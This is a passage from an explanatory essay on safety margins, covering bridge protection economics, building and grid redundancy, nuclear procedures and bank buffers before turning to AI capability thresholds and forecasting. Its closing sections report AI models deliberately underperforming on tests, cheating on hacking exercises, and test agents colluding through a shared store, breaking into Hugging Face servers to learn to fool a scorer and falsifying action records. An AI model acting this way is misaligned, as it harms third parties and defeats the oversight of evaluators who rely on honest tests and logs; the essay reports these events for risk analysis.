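| Assumed replacement cost | Value at a 3% discount rate | Value at a 7% discount rate |
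|---|---|---|
| $5.2 billion | $489 million | $210 million |
| $1.7 billion | $160 million | $69 million |

Two nearby bridges suggest what the protection might have cost. The Delaware Memorial Bridge's new dolphins cost $89 million, according to the Delaware River and Bay Authority's *DRBA Celebrates Completion of Ship Collision Protection System* (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Maryland Plans $160M Safety Upgrade for Bay Bridge* describes similar plans for the Chesapeake Bay Bridge. The NTSB warns that costs at one bridge do not transfer directly to another because conditions differ.

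At $5.2 billion, protection would have been well worth either price. But an owner doing this calculation in 2023 would probably have assumed a figure nearer $1.7 billion. Protection at $89 million would then have been worthwhile at 3% but not at 7%, and protection at $160 million would only just have broken even at 3%. The case for protecting the bridge was good, but it looks much stronger now than it would have in 2023.

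The table leaves out the six deaths and the closure of the port. The deaths would add about $80 million to the loss at the $13 million or so per life that American transport officials use, and a daytime collapse could have killed many more people. The US Justice Department puts the damage from the collision at $5 billion or more, according to MarineLink's *Historic Settlement Finalized for Dali Allision with Francis Scott Key Bridge*, but that figure may already include the bridge, so adding it to the bridge's cost could count the bridge twice. However, the old bridge would have needed replacing eventually, so the collapse only brought part of that expense forward.

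The total can also hide an addition that isn't worth making. Suppose the owner could have bought protection in three stages of $60 million each. This example uses $5.2 billion and 3%, and its figures are invented apart from the starting rate.

| Stage | Yearly chance of collapse afterwards | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0010 | $333 million |
| Second | 0.0004 | $104 million |
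| Third | 0.0002 | $35 million |

All three together cost $180 million and are worth $472 million, but the owner should stop after the second, because the third costs more than it saves. With only the first two, the bridge's yearly chance of collapse would still be four times the limit for critical bridges. AASHTO normally requires engineers to apply that limit, but the NTSB notes that it allows a cost-benefit calculation for existing bridges that need new protection, if the owner has first calculated the yearly chance of collapse.

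Pier protection for the new bridge will cost more than $1 billion. The Banner reports that this is about a quarter of the budget, and that the state dropped a cheaper design with rock islands. Protection at that price would have paid for itself on the old bridge only if a collapse cost about $11 billion. The new bridge needs its own calculation because its main span is longer and its piers stand farther from passing ships.

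An owner may also have little reason to follow the rule, because others pay most of the loss. The federal government has agreed to cover the full cost of rebuilding the Key Bridge, minus whatever Maryland recovers in court. The ship's owner and operator have settled with the state for $2.25 billion. If the bridge's owner had expected to pay a tenth of the $5.2 billion replacement cost, protection would have been worth only $49 million to it, less than the Delaware dolphins cost. The calculation should therefore count everyone's losses, and someone other than the owner may have to require or pay for the protection.

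### Designing for the loss of one part

The ship with the loose wire is an example of one kind of failure. Engineers have also developed protections by assuming that a system has been damaged, whatever the cause, and working out what would happen next.

On 16 May 1968 a tenant on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey block in east London, lit her gas stove and set off an explosion. It blew out the concrete wall panels that held up the floors above. Those floors fell, and their weight brought down the floors below. A corner of the building collapsed, and four people died. The inquiry found that high winds or a fire could have started the same kind of collapse.

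From 1970, British building rules required designers of taller buildings to limit such collapses. In the version of the test many countries now use, the engineer removes one column or section of supporting wall from the calculation, without asking what might have destroyed it, and checks how much of the building would fall. She then puts it back and removes the next. English guidance typically limits the loss to 15% of a storey's floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, and the damage must not spread beyond the adjacent storeys.

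Removing a column doubles the distance the beam above must span. The bending effect of an evenly spread load grows with the square of the span, so it quadruples. Designers can make the beam stronger, or tie the floors and beams together firmly enough that they hang like a cable. The building may be beyond repair afterwards, but it stands long enough for people to get out.

The test covers the loss of one support at a time. In 1995 a truck bomb outside the Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City brought down three columns along the front. They had supported a large beam that held up the columns of the floors above, and about half the building collapsed. The attack killed 168 people. A building that passes the test will probably withstand a bomb better than one that fails it, but it might not survive losing three columns.

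Power grids have a similar rule, called N−1, which requires a grid with *N* components to keep working after it loses any one of them. Some engineers already followed it before 9 November 1965, when a relay at a hydroelectric station in Ontario disconnected one of five lines carrying power towards Toronto because it had been set for smaller loads than the line was by then carrying. The power shifted to the other four lines, which disconnected within seconds, and the disturbance spread until about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States had no electricity. Utilities responded by setting up regional councils to write common reliability standards, which made N−1 a general rule.

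The rule works by keeping some capacity idle. If five lines can each carry 100 megawatts, the operator may send only 400 through them, so that any four can carry the full load if the fifth fails. With two lines, she could send only 100, leaving half the capacity idle. After a loss, she has to rearrange the flows so that the grid could survive another one. Until she does, the rule gives no protection against a second loss. It also doesn't help much when one condition disconnects many components, as the rising voltage did in Spain.

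### Responding without a diagnosis

A protection can also depend on operators who may not know what has gone wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Under the emergency procedures of the time, operators had to identify the accident and then follow the instructions for it. The reactor was short of water, but instruments showed a high level in one tank, so the operators concluded that the system had too much and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

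American regulators then had plants rewrite their procedures around symptoms. Operators now watch a few functions that every reactor needs, such as stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core and carrying heat away. If one is in danger, they restore it first and look for the cause later. For example, if the cooling water gets too close to its boiling point, they keep pumping water in, whether the leak is through a stuck valve or a broken pipe. The operators at Three Mile Island had enough readings to see that the water was boiling, so this procedure would probably have saved the core.

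Symptom-based procedures need working instruments and pumps. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded its emergency generators, batteries and switchboards. Operators lost most of their readings, and although they got some back by connecting car batteries, three reactors melted down.

In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of power and normal cooling from any extreme outside event. The industry's answer, called FLEX, has three stages. The plant relies first on its installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally on equipment from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix. A site keeps one more set of the essential portable equipment than it has reactors. Planners could prepare without predicting whether a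 flood, a storm or an earthquake would cut the power, but they had to make sure that the same event would not also destroy the portable equipment or block the road to it.

### Building bank capital before a threat appears

After the crisis of 2007–09, international regulators created the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and that regulators can release in bad ones. Suppose a bank has about $100 billion of loans and must hold capital equal to 10% of them, of which 2 percentage points are the buffer. It has $10.5 billion of capital and loses $1.5 billion. To meet the requirement with the remaining $9 billion, it would have to shrink its lending to $90 billion, which would hurt borrowers in the middle of a recession. If the regulator releases the buffer, the requirement falls to 8%, and $9 billion can support $112.5 billion of loans.

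Under the original plan, regulators would raise the buffer when credit was growing dangerously fast. The 2020 pandemic did not follow a credit boom, and most euro-area countries had a buffer of zero when it arrived. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 and estimated that this would allow banks to lend up to £190 billion more to businesses. The estimate doesn't show how much more banks actually lent because of the cut.

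Banks also have buffers that they may draw on in bad times without regulators releasing them, if they accept limits on dividends and bonuses. These buffers protect a bank's creditors, but they do little for its borrowers if the bank is afraid to use them. *Caution: do not cross!* (2022), by Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues at the European Central Bank, found from pandemic loan records that banks with little capital above their buffers cut lending compared with other banks, even after allowing for government support. Firms that depended on these banks also cut jobs.

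This is a good reason to hold more of the capital in a form that the regulator can release. By July 2023 Britain had rebuilt its buffer to 2%, its normal setting when risks are neither high nor low, and Sweden and the Netherlands had reached 2% by 2024. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, found some evidence that lower requirements supported lending in 2020. But governments guaranteed many loans and paid many wages during the pandemic, so banks' losses were small. The buffers have not yet had to absorb large losses in a deep recession without that help.

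Capital requirements have a cost when nothing goes wrong. Adrian, Covitz and Liang (2013), in *Financial Stability Monitoring*, point out that policies that make crises less likely may do so only by making credit more expensive in normal times. They designed a monitoring programme for the Federal Reserve that could show where such policies are worth that cost. Because shocks are hard to predict, it looks for weaknesses in four areas:

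- Large, closely connected institutions, which supervisors examine with stress tests and with measures of how losses would spread between firms.
- Shadow banking, meaning chains of lending that work like a bank but lack deposit insurance and access to central bank loans.
- Asset markets, where prices far above normal could fall sharply.
- Households, businesses and governments outside the financial sector, which may have borrowed too much.

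Adrian and colleagues also had reason to look for weaknesses early because the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, limited the government's power to rescue a single failing firm, so a crisis might be harder to stop once it began. Bernanke adds that capital ratios reflect past conditions and can be slow to show a rapid change, so the Federal Reserve also uses stress tests and market prices.

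A stress test, however, requires choosing a trigger. In February 2023, the Federal Reserve published its main scenario for that year's tests, a deep recession in which interest rates fell. A month later, Silicon Valley Bank failed because interest rates had risen. Capital that a bank builds to pass a test can absorb losses from other causes, but the test won't show that the bank is unusually exposed to those causes.

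### Several layers, and what they share

Relying on one protection is risky when nobody knows what it will face. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the defences against human extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. Extinction requires all three to fail, so

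P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it becomes global)

If each of the three probabilities is 10%, their product is 0.1%. Halving any one halves the product, so the planner should compare what each halving would cost. Early improvements to a neglected layer are often cheap, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should usually invest significantly in all three layers.

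Resilience depends least on knowing the trigger. A way to produce food without sunlight would help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, since each could darken the sky, but it would do little against a pandemic. Nobody can measure the formula's three probabilities well, so it is more useful for spotting a neglected layer than for calculating the chance of extinction.

In the formula, each later probability depends on the earlier failure, because one event can weaken several layers. For example, a war could start a pandemic by damaging a laboratory and also stop countries from cooperating to contain it. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates would then greatly underestimate the probability that they all fail.

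Backup generators show how large the error can be. Suppose each generator fails to start once in a hundred attempts. If two generators fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But suppose 5% of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables every generator, such as a flood or bad fuel. The chance that all of them fail is then

| Generators | If failures are independent | If 5% of failures are shared |
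|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The third generator adds almost no protection, because the shared cause now accounts for nearly every failure. The money would be better spent on a different kind of backup in a different place. Of the 13 emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi, only one still supplied power after the tsunami, and it helped operators save two reactors. It was air-cooled, so it didn't need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked, and both the generator and its switchboard were above the flood.

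### How protection wears away

A margin can disappear without any shock. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how this happens in organisations. Managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort, so both keep adjusting how they work. Most adjustments that reduce safety have no visible effect, especially in a system with several protections, because when one is weakened the others still hold. The organisation drifts towards the edge of safe operation until an ordinary variation in someone's work causes an accident. Rasmussen argued that without that act, another would probably have caused an accident later.

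When the *Dali*'s crew used a flushing pump in place of the ship's automatic fuel pumps, they may have lost a protection without any sign of it, because the flushing pump worked well enough on an ordinary day. Federal prosecutors allege that the managers knowingly ran the ship with unsafe changes that undermined its electrical backups, gCaptain reports, but nobody has proved this in court.

In finance, a long calm period can have the same effect. Bernanke suggests that stability may reduce the incentive to take precautions, and Adrian and colleagues argue that investors demand less reward for risk in good times and so take more risk. Stricter rules for banks can also push borrowers to lenders that the rules don't cover. The regulator then measures a healthy margin at the banks while the whole system's margin shrinks.

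Rasmussen doubted that wider margins alone would solve the problem, because people under pressure tend to use them up. He recommended showing workers where the limits of safe operation are and letting them practise working near them. A planner should therefore measure the protection that actually exists. She should pull a breaker to see whether the backup starts, and count a disabled backup as a smaller margin even if nothing has gone wrong. Rasmussen based his account largely on studies of major accidents, so it explains how margins can erode but not how often they do. Some organisations notice the erosion and correct it.

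### When to defend against a particular trigger

General protection is often less effective against any one trigger than a defence designed for it, but it can prevent more failures overall. The pumping station would fail 0.10 times a year on average, with pump breakdowns causing 60% of failures. Suppose the town can afford either new pumps that never break down or a portable pump on high ground that works in seven out of ten failures, whatever their cause. The new pumps would prevent 0.06 failures a year, and the portable pump would prevent 0.07.

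If the operator allows for causes that nobody has listed, the total rises to about 0.118 failures a year. The portable pump then prevents 0.083 failures a year, while the new pumps still prevent 0.06. But if pump breakdowns caused 90% of failures, and the operator's records were good enough to show it, the new pumps would be the better choice. At equal cost, a specific defence is better when it stops a larger share of all failures than the general protection does. The specific defence's share is the trigger's share of failures multiplied by the fraction of those failures that the defence stops.

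The Delaware Memorial Bridge meets this condition for ship strikes. Its eight new dolphins, each 80 feet across, don't protect it from earthquakes, scour or corrosion. But a large ship can destroy a whole tower, and no affordable general protection would keep a suspension bridge standing after it lost a tower. The new Key Bridge will combine both approaches. It will be cable-stayed, and the NTSB notes that engineers consider such bridges redundant because they can carry their load after one member has failed. This protects the bridge if it loses a cable for any reason, but it will have only two main towers, so they need defences against ships.

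A barrier stops ships regardless of why they went off course, but it has its own safety margin, which can shrink. After a ship destroyed part of Florida's Sunshine Skyway Bridge in 1980 and killed 35 people, engineers put islands around the main piers of its replacement and dolphins near the others. They designed the largest of those dolphins to stop a loaded ship with a carrying capacity, or deadweight, of 23,000 tons moving at 10 knots. The *Dali*'s deadweight was about 80,000 tons. Shallow water might stop such a ship before it reached the outer piers, but the bridge's owner would need to check that as carefully as the dolphins' strength.

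## AI systems: how close to dangerous capability, and when

AI developers also publish safety thresholds, but nobody can calculate them from material strength, as for a pier, or from a balance sheet. The load is what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or doing AI research by itself. The capacity is the highest level of ability that the developer's current safeguards can handle. In practice, the margin is the gap between the model's test results and a capability threshold, the level at which the developer has said the model will need stronger safeguards.

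Crossing a capability threshold doesn't cause a disaster by itself. The threshold is more like the owner's limit on how far the shelf may sag than the weight that tears its brackets out of the wall.

### The thresholds and their buffers

Leading developers set thresholds for weapons, hacking and AI research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, a company has less time to prepare for every other danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes that policy. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version), and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version).

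| Developer | Threshold for AI research | Room left before the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the baseline pace, with AI plausibly causing much of the doubling; or a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost | The doubling counts as soon as Anthropic expects it |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than in the past; or a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Alert thresholds below the dangerous level |
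| OpenAI | High: help worth a capable mid-career engineer for every researcher, compared with 2024. Critical: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Some safeguards are due at High, before Critical |

The same pace of progress can count as dangerous by one company's standard but not by another's. If a developer's progress became two and a half times as fast, it would be over Anthropic's threshold but only halfway to OpenAI's Critical level. It might also be over Google DeepMind's threshold, depending on what "substantially" means in its definition.

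Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are the closest thing to an engineer's safety margin. The company tries to set them low enough that a model will trigger an alert before it reaches the dangerous level, even if it keeps improving between tests.

Developers first tried to measure such buffers in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase and a sixfold buffer. A model that passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the sixfold buffer lasts about nine months, and the 1.5-fold buffer left after fourfold growth lasts about two months. OpenAI planned in 2023 to test after every doubling, and Google DeepMind planned in 2024 to test after every sixfold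 increase.

This kind of buffer works only if the developer can predict what a model will be able to do with six times the compute. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer and couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

### From a gap to a number of months

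The length of the tasks that a model can complete is easier to interpret. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calls its measure the time horizon and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, are first timed on each task. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time the humans needed. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works.

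Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months. The best public models reach 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Because ability grows by a constant factor, the forecaster counts the margin in doublings:

months left = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

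None of the three policies in the table states its AI research threshold in hours, although Anthropic once used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a checkpoint. Suppose a developer decides it will need stronger safeguards at 108 hours. That is four times the present level, or two doublings, so AI systems would reach it in 7.2 months. The next table shows how that time changes if progress is faster or slower, or if the developer has set the threshold too high or too low.

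| True threshold | Doubling every 1.8 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 108 hours | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 14 months |
| 216 hours | 5.4 months | 10.8 months | 21 months |

With the ball in the bowl, a small error in the margin caused a huge error in the forecast time. Exponential growth has the opposite effect. At the present pace, placing the threshold ten times too high or too low moves the date by only a year. This makes the date easier to forecast, but it also means that even a very generous threshold gives developers little extra time. If the true threshold is below 27 hours, models have already crossed it.

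The present level is uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon had an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), a 13-fold range equal to more than 13 months of progress at the current rate. METR's older test suite contained few very long tasks, and METR warned that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Its newer tasks raise that limit.

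The forecast date also depends on the required reliability. If a model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, it reaches a threshold that requires 80% success about eight months later. That later date might matter to a planner worried about a model running a company's servers, but a planner worried about a model that can try a cyberattack a thousand times should use the earlier date, or one based on a still lower success rate.

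The formula also depends on the doubling time staying constant. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a fourfold gap takes 6.8 months to close instead of 7.2, and a thousandfold gap takes about 23 months instead of 36. Acceleration therefore affects forecasts of distant thresholds much more than forecasts of near ones.

### Real research takes longer to master

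METR's main measure covers tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest tasks for companies to train models on. METR has started to test judgement as well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

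OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents succeed at its own researchers' work. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon on real research would then be doubling about every five months, but the October horizon is only a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, which puts it roughly a year behind.

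Naam uses such company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. OpenAI's figures support him at the 80% success rate he uses. Extrapolating them to that rate, which is far outside the published range, gives a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Agents got much better at sometimes completing long tasks, but not much better at reliably completing short ones. However, researchers may hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

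Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. He objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people and that its tasks are unrealistic. For example, mistakes carry a penalty in few of them, and none involves working with or against others. METR accepts much of this. It adds that the times it recorded for humans are probably too long, because a newcomer needs longer than someone who knows the project, and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

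These criticisms are good reasons not to treat a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of an employee's work. They matter less when the benchmark is used to warn of harms that resemble its tasks. Breaking into a computer system is a software problem with a clear test of success, so METR's horizon probably predicts an AI's ability to do that better than its ability to run a research programme.

### A faster pace at Anthropic

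METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing staff and studying internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

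The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The factor also depends on the index's scale. If a point near the top represents a smaller improvement than a point lower down, progress may have sped up by less than the scores suggest.

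METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, so a buffer measured in computing power would not have shown the change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive. Models are improving only twice as fast, so something else may be holding research back, or the staff may have overestimated their productivity. METR found no significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the work.

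Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He says that publishing what drives the speed-up would increase the risk by showing competitors how to go faster. The argument is reasonable, but he acknowledges that it also suits Anthropic commercially.

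### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of research. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version of its report and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, almost exactly at the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by that date.

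An interval that runs from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to settle whether the value is 1.97 or 2. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its sale of shares, it declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

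There is a good reason to act before a measurement confirms the crossing. Benchmark scores reflect research that people did months earlier, and new safeguards take time to build. Suppose a developer needs two months to confirm a result and six more to strengthen its security. To be ready in time, it has to start eight months ahead, and the buffer it needs is

buffer = 2^(lead time / doubling time)

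With a doubling time of 3.6 months, eight months of warning requires a buffer of a factor of 4.7. If progress becomes twice as fast, it requires a factor of 22. A fixed buffer therefore gives less warning as progress speeds up, and a developer that watches only the measured gap will act too late. Anthropic admits in its filing that it has in the past recognised an acceleration only after it happened.

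Developers have already strengthened safeguards without proof that a model had crossed a dangerous capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI did the same for biological and chemical risks with its ChatGPT agent.

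The expected cost also affects how early a developer should act. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company won't commit to following alone. Its plans at this threshold include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models. These measures cost far less than a pause, so under the rule of acting when the probability exceeds *C*/*L*, a much smaller chance of danger justifies them. Because declaring that a model has reached the threshold now leads to weaker measures, an early declaration is easier to make but gives less protection.

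Nobody will be able to score the declaration as a hit or a false alarm, just as nobody can score warnings that a climate system will tip "at some point". Zinner points out that the filing omits the names of the future models, the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and a date. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. Anthropic could make the forecast scorable without revealing its methods by publishing a probability that its pace will exceed twice the baseline within, say, 12 months.

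### How well people have forecast AI progress

Several recent forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress. Early in 2026 a METR researcher admitted to underestimating AI again, noting that agents had managed some well-specified software jobs, such as writing a web browser, that would take people weeks or months. The researcher no longer thought it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. About a dozen METR staff did well in an informal poll, giving on average a 68% chance that the time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. In November it was 27 hours.

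Extending METR's first published trend would have worked much less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon was about an hour and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have reached seven hours by November 2026, about a quarter of the 27 hours METR then measured on a newer set of tasks. Using only the latest models of the time, whose time horizon was doubling about every four months, a forecaster would have predicted 32 hours, so the choice of which period to extrapolate mattered more than any error in the measurements.

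Forecasts of the pace of research were also too low. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's report, several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz thinks they were partly correcting their failure to update sooner. He gives a bit less than an even chance, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, and warns planners to prepare for slower progress too.

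These cases do not show that forecasts will always predict progress later than it happens, because all of them were about 2026 and one burst of unexpected progress could have made them wrong in the same direction. Longer records include the opposite mistake. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The 2026 forecasts were also about test results and the pace of research. They show that models may reach a capability threshold sooner than expected, but nobody has a comparable record of forecasting when a model will cause a catastrophe.

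### Whether AI has a known margin at all

Engineers know the strength of a bridge pier because they have tested concrete and steel until they broke. Nobody has observed an AI system cause a catastrophe and recorded its capability at the time, so a developer's threshold is a judgement about which abilities a catastrophe would require. Two careful developers can set very different thresholds. A forecast of when a model will cross a company's threshold could therefore be correct while the time until disaster remained unknown.

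The measured level of capability is also doubtful, because a test shows only what a model did, not the most it can do. Better prompts, better tools or more computing power can raise its score. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

Unlike a pier, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In March 2026 METR raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. If a model failed on purpose, the measured margin could be badly wrong. Suppose a model has a true horizon of 27 hours and, again, a horizon at 80% success that is a fifth of that. If it deliberately failed one in three of the tasks it could have completed, its measured horizon would be about 7.5 hours, and it would look more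 than six months behind its true level.

An engineer can approve a bridge for 20-tonne lorries without knowing what weight would destroy it. Similarly, developers who don't know what level of capability would be catastrophic can argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability that every plausible route to disaster requires. This argument worked well for weak models, but it gets harder to make as models improve. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

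When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it looked for deliberate underperformance by using AI to review the model's written reasoning (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. The review is reliable only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and the checklist depends on the developer answering accurately. METR expects extending the approach to more capable models to take considerable work.

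Outside review can also expose a weak argument for a correct conclusion. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mainly on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The absence of reports is reassuring because many people had used the model for three months, but it would not be reassuring for a model used only inside the company.

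Tests can estimate the speed of progress more reliably than the margin. If they understate every model's ability by the same factor, they still give the right doubling time, just as Taleb and Douady's inaccurate ruler can still show that a child is growing. But if newer models are better at recognising tests and hide more of what they can do, the tests will understate the speed of progress and the forecast date will be too late. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the checks for hidden ability on each new model, including models that a company uses only internally.

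## AI systems: which failure comes first, and how to prepare

A forecast that models will soon be able to break into well-defended computers gives a date for an ability, not for an incident. For an incident, the model also has to reach a real network and attack something there, and the safeguards have to fail. The expected number of incidents is roughly

runs × chance of reaching real systems × chance of then attacking one × chance that safeguards fail

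This works like the formula for ships and bridges. Suppose a company does 10,000 test runs a year, a wrong setting connects one in 1,000 to the internet, the model attacks something in a fifth of those, and safeguards miss half the attacks. The company should expect one incident a year. Doubling how often the model attacks would double that rate, and making the wrong setting ten times rarer would cut it to one incident every ten years. The date of the first incident therefore depends on network settings as much as on the model.

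The same ability can lead to different incidents. Anthropic (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. In one case, a model attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed.

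### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent (a model that works by itself with software tools) must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

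About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

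Researchers had long predicted the general class of failure, reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI says it was already studying the problem a decade ago. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had found that every model in one of its analyses sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks the details of training matter as well as ability. A forecast of models' capabilities would therefore have been a poor guide even to how often they cheat.

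Hardly anyone had predicted the form the attack on Hugging Face took. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had wrong beforehand, including the number of agents, the amount of messaging and the motive. She had assumed that the agents wanted to steal answers, but they had already worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, although OpenAI had never put such a check in place, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it.

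Agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and they looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. METR found falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Most were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

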